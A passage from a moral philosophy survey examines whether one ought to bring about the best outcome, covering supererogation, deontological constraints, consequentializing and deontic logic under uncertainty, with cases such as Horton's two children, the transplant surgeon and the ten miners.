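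McNamara sets out to repair a flaw in the table's account of going beyond the call, which counts A as beyond the call if A holds in some acceptable world but in none of the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds. Suppose Tiny Tim is trapped in a burning building, and the least you can permissibly do is go for help. Rescuing him yourself is permissible and is more than the minimum, so it is beyond the call. But "you rescue Tim or fan the flames" also meets the definition, because it holds in an acceptable world where you rescue him and fails in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds. It therefore counts as beyond the call, although you could make it true by fanning the flames. McNamara's revised definitions require every world in which A holds to be better than the permissible minimum. Fanning the flames leads to worse worlds than going for help, so the disjunction no longer qualifies.

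### Saving both children, one or neither

In 2017, Joe Horton described a case that challenges the view that an act is permissible if its outcome ranks above some cut-off. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, lose both your arms to save one child, or lose both your arms to save both children. It seems permissible to do nothing, because saving either child requires such a great sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. But saving one child is better than saving neither, so if doing nothing meets the cut-off, it is hard to see how saving one could fall below it.

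Horton considered a further puzzle. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. That would discourage someone who is willing to save one child, but not both, from saving anybody. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses Horton's solution, which is that you may do nothing if you are unwilling to give up your arms to save either child, but if you are willing to give them up to save one, you can no longer appeal to that loss, so you ought to save both.

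Pummer raises two objections to Horton's view. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so the view implies that nobody ever performs a supererogatory act of this kind. Second, the view gives too much weight to what people are willing to do. Suppose you and a miser each face the choice and each do nothing, but you were willing to give up your arms and he was not. Horton's view implies that you acted wrongly and the miser didn't.

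Pummer instead rejects the step from the two plausible judgments to the implausible one. That step assumes that if you have two permissible options and a wrong one, and you are not going to take one of the permissible options, you ought to take the other. This often gives the right result. For example, a guest who won't praise the cooking ought to keep quiet about it rather than insult it. But suppose there are two buttons, each of which would drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. One would save a hundred children, and the other would save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. You are permitted to press neither. Pressing the first is wrong, because you could save the foot as well without any further sacrifice. It would be absurd to conclude that, if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die.

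Pummer instead proposes a conditional permission, on which you may save only one child if you are not going to save both. This doesn't make saving only one permissible without qualification, but it avoids the advice to leave both to die. Pummer's treatment seems better than Horton's because it fits what most people would say to a rescuer who has already decided not to save the second child.

McNamara models a related case from Ulla Wessels. In his version, the least you may do is donate 50 dollars, which saves one life. Donating 5,000 dollars saves 100 lives, and donating 5,050 saves 200. Some people think donating exactly 5,000 is wrong because another 50 dollars would save 100 more people, even though it is far better than the permissible minimum. Wessels calls this a hole in the supererogatory range. McNamara's logic can represent the hole because worlds that are better than some acceptable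 world may be unacceptable. It also lets us say that the donor goes permissibly beyond the call of duty in giving at least 5,000 dollars, and does wrong only in giving exactly that.

Such holes cannot exist if anything at least as good as something permissible is also permissible, a principle McNamara labels "good as OK is OK". He finds the principle attractive and suggests that in Horton's case the rescuer ought to save both children and not just one, but that saving just one is permissible. If it were not, we might have to tell a woman who has lost an arm saving a child that the least she could have done was call for help. By saying that she ought to have saved both, McNamara can criticize her choice without calling it wrong. But the criticism may be too mild, since she gained nothing by letting the other child die.

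### What a sacrifice can justify

Looking at what the agent would lose under each alternative helps us keep both of Horton's original judgments. Gordon-Solmon (2020) does this in an abstract for a talk on the case. The agent's prerogative protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she gives them up, it no longer protects anything, and she has a duty to save both children.

Samuel Scheffler had proposed a general principle of this kind in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Roughly, you may choose a worse outcome if it is worse by no more than some fixed multiple of what it would cost you to choose the better one. Suppose that each child's life is worth 100, your arms are worth 30, and the multiple is 10:

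- Saving both children is better than doing nothing by 170, after we subtract the loss of your arms. It would cost you 30, and ten times 30 is 300. Doing nothing is permissible.
- Saving both is better than saving one by 100. It would cost you nothing extra. Saving only one is wrong.

Shelly Kagan objected that the same principle also permits you to harm people. Suppose you would gain an inheritance worth 15 to you by killing a stranger whose life is worth 100. Killing him makes the outcome worse by 85. If you refrained, you would lose 15, and ten times 15 is 150, which is more than 85, so the principle permits you to kill him. To avoid this, we would need a separate rule against harming people, which the appeal to sacrifice does not supply.

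In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argued more generally that nobody has satisfactorily defended options, the philosophical term for permissions to do less than the best. Defenders often say that morality has to reflect the special concern people naturally have for their own interests. Kagan replied that this concern comes partly from how faintly we imagine the suffering of others. If the soldier's beliefs about his comrades' deaths were as vivid as his beliefs about his own, he might be far more willing to cover the grenade.

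Kagan's argument about harm is strong against anyone who accepts options without constraints, as Scheffler did, but weaker against someone who accepts both. That person can say that the sacrifice excuses you from helping the stranger but doesn't permit you to harm him, because you have no claim to his life. Kagan would ask for a justification of that distinction, and anyone who thinks it is ever wrong to bring about the best outcome needs one anyway.

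### When the best is wrong

A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and one healthy visitor whose organs match. He can save all five by killing the visitor. Suppose that the operations are certain to succeed, nobody will ever find out, and the six people are alike in every relevant way. The outcome in which five people live seems better than the one in which one lives, but it also seems that the surgeon must not kill the visitor. Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, draws the familiar conclusion that the ends do not always justify the means.

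Maximisers often reply that killing patients would not have the best results in a real hospital, since operations fail, secrets come out, and people would stop going to surgeons they couldn't trust. They are right, and this explains why utilitarians can support firm rules for surgeons. But we have supposed that none of this will happen, and the killing still seems wrong. Maximisers can add that our reactions developed in ordinary conditions and are unreliable in such a strange case. This weakens the counterexample but doesn't show that the killing is permissible.

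In McNamara's logic, two worlds are enough to represent the surgeon's case. In one the visitor lives and the five die, and in the other the surgeon kills the visitor and the five live. The second world is better, but only the first is acceptable. "Good as OK is OK" rules this out. Some world is always acceptable, and the best world is at least as good as that one, so the best world must be acceptable too. The principle therefore yields a weaker version of the inference, from "this outcome would be best" to "you may do what ensures it". The surgeon's case challenges even this weaker version, though Urmson's heroes do not.

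Robert Nozick showed that giving killing a very low value is not enough to explain why killing the visitor is wrong. Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, somebody else will kill two. If killings are what make outcomes bad, you should kill the one, because there will then be fewer killings. Most people who think the surgeon must not kill also think you must not kill here. They treat the rule against killing as a constraint on what each person may do, rather than a goal of having fewer killings.

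Scheffler found such constraints puzzling. If killing innocent people is so objectionable, how can it be wrong to kill one when that is the only way to prevent more killings of exactly the same kind? Someone who respects the constraint is supposed to care how many such killings there are. Scheffler found a rationale for allowing people to look after their own interests, but none for forbidding them to minimise violations of the constraint.

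One reply is that each of us is responsible mainly for what we do ourselves. But suppose a bomb you planted yesterday is about to kill two people, and you can stop it only by killing a third. If you do, you will have killed one person instead of two, yet killing the third person still seems wrong. Responsibility for our own conduct must therefore involve something other than reducing the number of violations we commit.

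Thomas Nagel located the problem in what the agent aims at. To kill someone as a means, you have to aim at his death and adjust what you do if he looks likely to survive. This captures something disturbing about the surgeon, who has to make sure the visitor dies. But it does not cover harm that people foresee without intending, and a sceptic will ask why what you aim at should matter more than another person's life.

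Frances Kamm looked instead at the victim. If you were permitted to kill one person to prevent two killings, everybody would be the kind of being that others may kill for this purpose. If this is forbidden, everybody has a higher status, which she calls inviolability. The two people who are killed still have this status, because killing them is wrong. This answers Scheffler's puzzle, since killing the one would save lives without making anyone more inviolable. Its weakness is that people could also have a different status, being so important that others must do whatever it takes to save them. We need a reason to think that inviolability is more important, and Kamm's opponents will suspect that any such reason already assumes the constraint.

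Constraints are therefore easier to believe in than to explain. This is not unusual for a moral judgment, and few people are more confident of the maximising premise than they are that the surgeon should not harm his visitor.

### Whether there is a best outcome

Philippa Foot thought that Scheffler's puzzle begins with a mistake. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she asked why consequentialism remains attractive to people who dislike its conclusions. She answered that it can seem that it is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Anyone who accepts this and agrees that the surgeon could bring about the better state of affairs will struggle to explain why he shouldn't. Foot recommended that we not accept the description of the surgeon's outcome as a "better state of affairs".

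Foot accepted that people talk sensibly about good states of affairs. When someone says "It's a good thing that it rained", the standard usually depends on what the speaker wants, so a farmer and a holidaymaker can disagree without either being mistaken. Morality supplies another standard through the virtue of benevolence, which gives us reason to want other people to do well. A benevolent person will hope that rescuers find survivors after an earthquake, and will think it better if they find five than if they find one. But justice, another virtue, limits what we may do out of benevolence. If justice rules out killing the visitor, Foot thought, we need not admit that killing him would still produce the best outcome from a moral point of view, because there is no moral standpoint outside the virtues from which to rank the outcomes.

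Judith Jarvis Thomson reached a similar conclusion by examining the word "good". She developed Geach's point that nothing is just good in the way that something can be just red. Things are good in some respect, such as good for a person, good at chess or good to eat. If so, "the best outcome" is incomplete until we say in what way it is best. The killing would be good for the five patients and bad for the visitor, and on Thomson's view there is no further question whether it would be good, period.

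Both objections block step 1 in the surgeon's case, before the argument reaches any claim about duty. They have little effect on the morning drive, where it is best for the father that he arrive with the scans and nobody else's interests are at stake. A maximiser can try to restore step 1 in the surgeon's case by specifying a standard, for instance that the best outcome is the one an impartial and benevolent spectator would prefer. Foot could accept that this gives "the best outcome" a sense. But the maximising premise then means that our duty is always to do what such a spectator would want. That amounts to claiming that benevolence should override justice, and it no longer seems irrational to deny it.

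Scheffler replied to Foot in the same year. He argued that the puzzle does not require a ranking of outcomes from outside morality, because people who believe in the constraint already think that killings are bad and that it would be better if there were none. If you accept a goal and can achieve it better in one way than in another, it is normally rational to choose the better way. Constraints seem to be an exception, so we still want an explanation. This reply succeeds against the suggestion that the puzzle is merely verbal, but it doesn't show that we may pursue the goal of preventing killings by killing, which Foot denied.

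### Building the act into the ranking

Some maximisers meet these objections by agreeing with the critic about which actions are wrong and changing their ranking of outcomes accordingly. This procedure is known as consequentialising, and Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's instructions for it. We take the features of an action that are relevant according to a moral theory and count them among the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. In the surgeon's case, an outcome in which he kills the visitor could rank below one in which five patients die of natural causes.

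Nozick's case needs something more, because the outcome in which you obey the constraint contains two killings instead of one. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, illustrates this with an absolute rule against lying, which becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Similarly, your killing one person can be worse than the other man's killing two in your ranking, and better in his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three motives for consequentialising and warns that many objections apply to only some of them. The main questions for the inference from the best outcome to the duty are whether consequentialising always works and how it affects step 1.

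If every moral theory could be rewritten in this way, the claim that we ought to maximise the good would be compatible with any view about what we ought to do, and so would be empty. Brown argues that the claim isn't empty even if "the good" means whatever we ought to maximise, a definition that favours the consequentialiser. On this definition, he says, the claim still implies that there is exactly one thing we ought to maximise, so it isn't a tautology. He compares "the good" to "phlogiston", which chemists introduced as a name for the substance that burning bodies release. "Burning bodies release phlogiston" wasn't a tautology, because there turned out to be no such substance.

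Brown represents outcomes as possible worlds and a theory of the good as a single complete ranking of them. An action is right when no available outcome ranks above its own. He proves that a moral theory fits some ranking of this kind exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality. Which outcomes are permissible to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas. At least one option is always permissible.
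- Dominance. If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is not right in any other choice that includes x. (Horty's dominance, which compares actions case by case, is a different idea.)

Constraints violate agent neutrality, as Nozick's case shows. A theory with absolute prohibitions violates the condition against dilemmas if someone can face a situation where every option breaks one. Satisficing violates dominance. Suppose an outcome is good enough when it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so choosing 100 is right and choosing 80 is wrong. If we replace 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and choosing 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available.

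A theory that allows self-sacrifice fails in the same way. Brown discusses Theodore Sider's proposal that an action is right if it maximises either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent. Suppose there are three possible outcomes for you and one other person, in which you each get one unit of well-being, only the other person gets one, or only you get one. If all three are available, you may choose the equal outcome or the one that benefits only the other person, but not the one that benefits only you. If only the last two are available, you may choose either, because their totals are the same. Benefiting only yourself is therefore wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although benefiting only the other person is right in both.

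Horton's case also violates dominance. When you can do nothing, save one child, or save both, doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong. If you could not save the second child, saving one would be permissible and even heroic, and doing nothing would still be an option. No single ranking of the outcomes can give both results.

Consequentialisers have two ways to resist. They can make the good relative to agents, so that everyone shares the aim of maximising what is good relative to himself or herself. Brown objects that any theory that fits one such ranking fits many, because how an outcome for you compares with an outcome for me never affects what either of us may do. There is then no single thing that is the good. This seems a rather technical defect, since the rival rankings would agree about every choice that anyone could face. But the change of ranking matters for the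 five steps. Step 1 becomes the claim that the outcome is best relative to this agent, rather than simply best. Any spectator might judge which outcome is simply best, but a spectator's judgment that it would be better if five people lived is no evidence of what is best relative to the agent.

They can also describe outcomes more finely. Brown's proof assumes that any set of worlds could be the options of any agent, and he admits that this is unrealistic. A world in which you save one child but could have saved two is arguably different from a world in which you could have saved only one. If every outcome includes who acted and what else that person could have done, no outcome ever appears in two different choices. Agent neutrality and dominance then have no cases to apply to, and we can find a ranking for almost any theory that has no dilemmas.

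Even this ranking fails to represent going beyond the call of duty. If doing nothing and saving both children are both permissible, Brown's definition requires them to rank equally, so the person who gives up her arms to save the children brings about nothing better than the person who does nothing. A separate ranking could express our admiration for her, but she would have no duty to bring about the outcome at the top of it, so Urmson's objection would apply to that ranking too.

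So consequentialising can make step 5 follow from step 1, but only by making step 1 depend on verdicts like the one in step 5. We can know that the surgeon's best outcome is the one in which five patients die only if we already know that he may not kill the visitor.

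## When the agent does not know which action leads to the best outcome

Few agents know as much about the results of their actions as the surgeon, who knows exactly what killing his visitor would achieve. The woman in the car has to decide now whether to turn round, but she cannot tell whether the roads will be clear. Philosophers disagree about whether her duty depends on the facts, including what the traffic will do, or on her evidence about the traffic. Or perhaps people have duties only where some action cannot turn out worse than the alternatives, which is roughly what Horty's dominance ought requires.

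### Adding probabilities to the gamble

Without probabilities, Horty's account permits Ruth either to gamble her five dollars or to keep them. Suppose instead that she knows she will win with probability p. Gambling then has an expected value (a probability-weighted average) of 10p, and keeping the money has an expected value of 5. We can now define an expected ought: an agent ought to bring about a result exactly when every action with the highest expected value guarantees it.

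| Chance of winning | Expected value of gambling | Identity thesis | Dominance ought | Expected ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Gamble | No duty | Keep the money |
| 0.5 | 5 | Gamble | No duty | No duty |
| 0.8 | 8 | Gamble | No duty | Gamble |

When the chance of winning is 0.1, the expected ought conflicts with the ought-to-be. It ought to be that Ruth gambles, but she ought to see to it that she does not. The dominance ought never conflicts with the ought-to-be in this way. That is little advantage here, because Horty's account avoids the conflict only by requiring nothing of Ruth, even when she is almost certain to lose.

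Every duty that follows from dominance also holds under the expected ought. If K dominates L, then K is at least as good as L in every case and better in some. K therefore has the higher expected value, provided that every history has a positive probability and that the probabilities of the cases do not depend on what the agent does. So an action with the highest expected value is never dominated, and it guarantees whatever all the undominated actions guarantee.

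It also implies duties in cases where dominance implies none. Suppose it is worth 10 for the father to arrive on time with the scans, 6 for him to arrive on time without them, and 0 for him to lose the appointment. His daughter ought to turn round if her chance of getting back in time is above 0.6, and ought to drive on if it is below. Small changes in value also no longer make too much difference. When Ruth's aunt offers her slightly less, so that refraining would leave her with 9.99 dollars, she still ought to refrain unless her chance of winning is above 0.999.

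The definition does not specify where the probabilities come from. Before a fair toss, the chance of heads is 0.5, and Ruth's evidence supports the same figure. If the coin has already landed under a cup, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but she still has no more reason to expect heads than tails. An expected value of 5 for her bet is then based only on her evidence. Whether she has a duty to bet on the side that is actually up depends on whether her evidence or the facts determine her duties.

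### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Philosophers often test this with a case in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You do not know which shaft they are in, flood water is rising, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten will live. If you block the other one, all the water will run into theirs and kill them all. If you block neither, the water will divide between the shafts and drown only the lowest miner. Kolodny and MacFarlane use the case in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) to argue about the logic of "if" and "ought". Marra reports in *Deontic Modality in Rationality and Reasoning* (2019) that they took it from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan.

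If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. You would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that the miners were in A for blocking A to have a higher expected value than blocking neither. It therefore seems clear that you ought to block neither.

The five steps instead imply that you ought to block a shaft. The best outcome still possible is that all ten miners live, which requires blocking a shaft. So it ought to be that you block a shaft, and so you ought to block one. Ruth's gamble could leave her richer than any alternative would, and at worst it costs her five dollars. But if you act on the conclusion here by picking a shaft at random, you have an even chance of killing all ten miners in an attempt to save one more than you would by blocking neither.

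The verdicts of Horty's two oughts depend on whether the miners' location is already settled. Marra distinguishes uncertainty, where there is a fact the agent does not know, from indeterminacy, where there is no fact yet. In the original case, the miners are already in one of the shafts. Their location would be indeterminate if they instead chose a shaft at the moment you put down the sandbags.

| | The miners are already in shaft A | Their location is still open |
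|---|---|---|
| Identity thesis | Block A | Block one shaft or the other |
| Dominance ought | Block A | No duty |
| Expected ought, at even odds | Block neither | Block neither |

If the miners are already in A, each of your actions has a single outcome, and blocking A has the best one, so you ought to block A under both the identity thesis and the dominance ought. If their location is still open, there are two best histories, and you block a shaft in each. The identity thesis then implies that you must not leave both shafts open, although most people would do that. None of the three actions dominates another, so on Horty's account you may take any of them, including blocking a shaft at random.

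The case also raises a logical problem. It seems that if the miners are in A, you ought to block A, and if they are in B, you ought to block B. They are in A or in B. So either you ought to block A or you ought to block B, which contradicts the judgment that you ought to block neither. Marra distinguishes three responses: accepting the conclusion, denying a premise, and rejecting the reasoning. Kai von Fintel, for example, denies the two conditionals. He thinks they sound true only because we add an unstated assumption, presumably that you know where the miners are.

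Kolodny and MacFarlane accept the premises and reject modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". On their view, as *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) explains it, information affects a deliberating agent's "ought" by limiting which possibilities are relevant and helping determine how they rank. When we suppose that the miners are in A, we add this to the information, and blocking A is then best. But if they are in A and you don't know it, the information has not changed, and blocking neither is still best. So "they are in A" and "if they are in A, you ought to block A" can both be true while "you ought to block A" is false. Willer (2012) resists giving up modus ponens here, although he thinks it fails for some other conditionals.

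### Whether ignorance changes the duty or only excuses

Objectivists accept that you ought to block A or ought to block B, because they think duty depends on the facts. If the miners are in A, you ought to block A, even if you cannot find out where they are. Moore held a view of this kind in *Ethics*. He recognised that, on this view, some actions that any sensible person would have chosen are wrong, and replied that an agent can act wrongly without deserving blame.

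Peter Graham gives a similar reply. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, he uses "subjectivism" for views on which wrongness depends on the agent's perspective on her situation, not on what she wants. According to *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do*, he thinks these cases seem to refute objectivism only because we confuse acting rightly with not being blameworthy. This explanation is plausible when a doctor prescribes a drug on excellent evidence and it unexpectedly kills the patient. We can say that she did the wrong thing but that nobody should blame her.

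The excuse of an honest mistake is harder to apply when the agent knows that her action is not the best. In an example Frank Jackson published in 1991, a doctor can give her patient a drug that will relieve his condition but not cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Surely she ought to give him the safe drug. But she knows that one of the others would be better, so if her duty is to do what is actually best, as objectivists hold, she knows that giving the safe drug is wrong. The objectivist therefore cannot say that she is mistaken about her duty, and it seems that a conscientious doctor would deliberately do wrong.

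An objectivist can reply that some wrongs are worse than others, and that a conscientious person tries above all to avoid the grave ones. The doctor therefore rightly accepts that she will certainly commit the minor wrong of failing to cure the patient, because she avoids a serious risk of killing him, which would be a terrible wrong. This explains her choice well, but it means that the doctor weighs possible wrongs by their probability, much as someone who maximises expected value weighs possible outcomes. In the miners case, the objectivist would compare one certain death with an even chance of ten deaths, and would leave both shafts open. She differs from her opponents mainly in refusing to call this a duty.

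The disagreement may then look verbal, since one "ought" could depend on the facts and another on the evidence. Graham denies this. He thinks Kantians and utilitarians share a single notion of wrongness when they argue about which actions are wrong, and we can still ask whether that notion depends on the facts or on the agent's evidence. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* defends a stricter objectivism, which rejects the subjective "ought" altogether and holds that in cases of risk and ignorance, we cannot know what we ought to do and any way of deciding is objectively arbitrary. This is hard to accept in the miners case, because a rescuer who blocks a shaft at random, with ten lives at stake, seems to make a worse decision than one who leaves both open, not just a riskier one.

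### Advice from someone who knows more

Conversations with better-informed people provide some of the best evidence for objectivism. Suppose you have concluded that you ought to block neither shaft, and a surveyor who knows where the miners are says, "No, you ought to block A." She seems to be disagreeing with you. If you had meant only that blocking neither was best given your evidence, you would have been right, and she would have had no reason to say "no". Objectivists can explain the exchange easily, because on their view you were both talking about what you ought to do given all the facts, and only she knew where the miners were.

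Someone who ties duty to evidence could say that hearing the surveyor changes your evidence, so you ought to block A once she has spoken. But she seems to be reporting a duty you already had. One could instead count her evidence together with yours from the start. Then she is right, but it is hard to see how you were entitled to your own conclusion, since for all you knew someone nearby knew more.

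But advice also causes trouble for objectivists. If the miners are in A, you objectively ought to block A. Blocking A entails blocking a shaft, so by inheritance you objectively ought to block a shaft. The same holds if they are in B, so you can know that you objectively ought to block a shaft without knowing where they are. Acting on this knowledge would still be reckless. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, use an argument of this kind to reject the idea that objective oughts have more authority whenever we know what they are.

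They suggest that an omniscient adviser who advised you to block the shaft the miners are in would thereby advise you to block a shaft. A blog post, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), objects that these are different pieces of advice. An omniscient and benevolent adviser would not advise you merely to block a shaft if you would then block the wrong one, and naming the right shaft changes what you would do. This seems correct about advice. But if objectivists use it to deny that you ought to block a shaft, they have to give up inheritance. When you would in fact block B, it would be true that you ought to block A and false that you ought to block a shaft. Jackson's semantics for the ought-to-be had the same kind of consequence for Ruth and for the nurse.

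In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) compares three views of what an agent ought to do: maximise actual value, maximise expected value, or do what she believes will maximise actual value. He defends a version of the second. The third is too lenient, since a careless doctor who convinced herself without checking that a deadly drug was the cure would have a duty to give it. Expected value depends instead on her evidence, which her confidence does not improve.

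A view like Zimmerman's can also explain why you should try to find out where the miners are. Objectivists may ask why you should bother if your present evidence already determines your duty. But telephoning the surveyor is itself an action you could take. If she can tell you for certain and the call causes no delay, you can expect to save ten miners by calling first and only nine by acting at once, so your present evidence makes it your duty to call first.

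Zimmerman acknowledges a drawback of his view. A person who does not know what she ought to do would benefit from a second "ought" based on what she does know. But on his view obligation already depends on expected value, so someone who cannot work out which action has the highest expected value may have no helpful answer to fall back on. This seems tolerable, because any standard for action can be hard to apply, and a further standard for people who find the first one difficult would eventually be difficult for somebody too.

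### Betting on a hidden coin

Logicians have tried to build this dispute into the theory of action. Epistemic stit logic adds the agent's knowledge to the tree of moments and histories. A situation is a moment together with one history that runs through it. The agent knows that A when A is true in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Horty found that his dominance ought gave the wrong results when he combined it with knowledge in this way. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) reports his three puzzles about a coin. Somebody has placed the coin heads up or tails up and hidden it. The agent, whom we can again call Ruth, may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 and an incorrect one pays nothing. Only the payment for refraining varies between the puzzles.

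If refraining pays 5, the correct bet dominates Ruth's other options, because the coin's position is already settled and each action has only one possible outcome. She therefore ought to bet on whichever side is facing up. She can work out that she ought to bet without seeing the coin, so on Horty's account she knows that she ought to gamble. Horty objected that the identity thesis gave her a duty to gamble, but his own theory gives her the same duty here, for a bet that looks just as risky to her.

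If refraining pays 10, Ruth should surely refrain. But refraining does no better than the correct bet, so it doesn't dominate that bet, and by the dominance test she has no duty to refrain. If refraining pays nothing, she ought to win, and she knows it. One of her actions guarantees that she wins, so she is able to win in stit logic's sense. But she doesn't know which action it is, so she cannot win knowingly, and knowing that she ought to win doesn't help her choose.

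Horty's solution relies on types of action. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) gives the example of opening a window, which is a type, while someone's opening a bedroom window at eight on a particular Monday is a token of it. Betting on heads is a type that wins at one of the moments Ruth cannot tell apart and loses at the other. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca accept that types solve the puzzles, but object that they complicate the logic. For instance, the moments an agent cannot tell apart must offer the same types, and there is no simple way to state this condition as an axiom when the logic's language has no terms for types.

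They propose two oughts in place of types. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought. For the subjective ought, they compare actions at every moment that might, as far as the agent knows, be the actual one. An action is subjectively at least as good as another when its results are at least as good at all those moments. The agent subjectively ought to see to something if every subjectively undominated action guarantees it at all those moments.

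| Payment for refraining | Objectively, Ruth ought to | Subjectively, Ruth ought to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | make the correct bet | do as she likes |
| 10 | make the correct bet or refrain | refrain |
| 0 | make the correct bet | bet on one side or the other |

In the case where refraining pays nothing, the 2019 paper lists it among the subjectively undominated actions. This appears to be a slip, since betting on heads is better than refraining if the coin is heads and no worse if it is tails. Either way, Ruth has no subjective duty to win, because no action guarantees at both moments that she wins.

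The objective and subjective oughts do not entail each other. When refraining pays 10, Ruth subjectively ought to refrain, but she is objectively permitted to bet. When refraining pays nothing, she objectively ought to win, but she has no subjective duty to do so. The subjective ought satisfies a stronger version of "ought implies can", since an agent can knowingly do whatever she subjectively ought to do. She also knows that she subjectively ought to do it. Zimmerman's worry about people who cannot tell what they ought to do does not arise in this logic, but only because the model assumes that agents have perfect insight into what they know.

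The subjective ought does not solve the miners problem. Blocking shaft A saves all ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B, blocking B does the reverse, and blocking neither saves nine either way. No action is at least as good as another at both of the moments you cannot tell apart, so you may do any of the three. The logic can yield a duty to block neither only if it represents how likely you think each location is.

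### Beliefs and an anaesthetist's chart

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add probabilities that represent the agent's degrees of belief. They use these to define a doxastic ought, a version of the expected ought with the agent's own probabilities. An agent doxastically ought to have seen to a result if every action that maximised expected value according to her beliefs guaranteed that result.

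Their example comes from the film *The Verdict* (1982). A patient needs urgent surgery, but the anaesthetic will kill him unless he has fasted for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but because of an error in the nurses' chart, the anaesthetist believes that he has fasted. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies.

In the model, giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if he has eaten. Withholding it is worth 0 either way. The anaesthetist objectively ought to have withheld it, because the patient had eaten. Subjectively, she had no duty in either direction, since giving it might have been better or worse than withholding it. But she thought it much more likely that he had fasted, so giving it had the higher expected value, and she doxastically ought to have given it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider this a good reason to excuse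 her.

Whether she is excused depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. With these values, giving the anaesthetic maximises expected value as soon as she thinks it more likely than not that the patient has fasted, which is a very low standard for a drug that may kill him. If his death were worth −1000, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. She might then have a duty to ask somebody when he last ate before relying on the chart. Her evidence must also support her degree of belief, because an anaesthetist who was certain without having looked at any chart would maximise expected value by her own estimate but would deserve no excuse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe their anaesthetist's belief as justified, but their definition of the doxastic ought does not require it to be.

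### When the action affects the probabilities

The student who considered passing and failing separately, and concluded that she ought to slack, overlooked that studying affects whether she passes. Notes from Ruhr University Bochum use invented probabilities to show how much this matters.

| | She passes | She fails | Chance of passing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student studies | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
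| The student slacks | 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Slacking is better by 2 in each column, but studying has the higher expected value because it makes her more likely to pass. She is in effect choosing between a good chance of 4 and a near certainty of 2, and comparing the actions within each column leaves out this difference in probability. If her chance of passing were the same whatever she did, slacking would have the higher expected value by 2. If slacking gives her a 0.1 chance of passing, studying has the higher expected value as long as it gives her more than a 0.6 chance.

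The student's argument for slacking has the same form as the argument about the miners. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, calls such arguments spurious dominance arguments and denies that accepting their premises logically commits anyone to their conclusions. He thinks decision theory's familiar requirement that a decision problem be well formed has logical grounds. The student's problem is not well formed if she uses passing and failing as the states of the world in which she has to act.

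The right choice is less clear when an action is evidence about which case holds but has no effect on it. In Newcomb's problem, which the Bochum notes also describe, you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing €1,000. A being who predicts such choices with 90 per cent accuracy has put €1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If we use the probability of each prediction given your choice, taking only the closed box has an expected value of €900,000, and taking both has an expected value of €101,000. But the €1,000,000 is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get €1,000 more by taking both.

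The student's work helps determine whether she passes, but your choice cannot change what is in the closed box. Causal decision theorists therefore assign the same probabilities to its possible contents for both choices, so taking both boxes always has an expected value €1,000 higher. Their opponents point out that people who take only the closed box usually leave with far more money.

A version of this dispute is implicit in the 2021 logic. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen change the values in the anaesthetist's case to show that the subjective and doxastic oughts can conflict. If the patient has fasted, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1. If he has eaten, both are worth 0. Giving it is never worse and may be better, so she subjectively ought to give it. But with the probabilities they choose, withholding it has the higher expected value, so she doxastically ought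 to withhold it. That can happen only if she thinks he is more than twice as likely to have fasted if she withholds the anaesthetic as he is if she gives it.

This reasoning would be odd, since nothing she does now can affect whether the patient ate before he arrived. If she assigns the same probability to his having fasted whichever action she takes, giving the anaesthetic has twice the expected value of withholding it, and the two oughts agree. The student cannot fix her argument by assigning the same probability to passing whether she studies or slacks, because her work does affect whether she passes. She needs to consider different cases, such as the different questions the examiner may have set, and ask how well she would answer them with and without studying.

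## When the best outcome depends on the agent's own later choices

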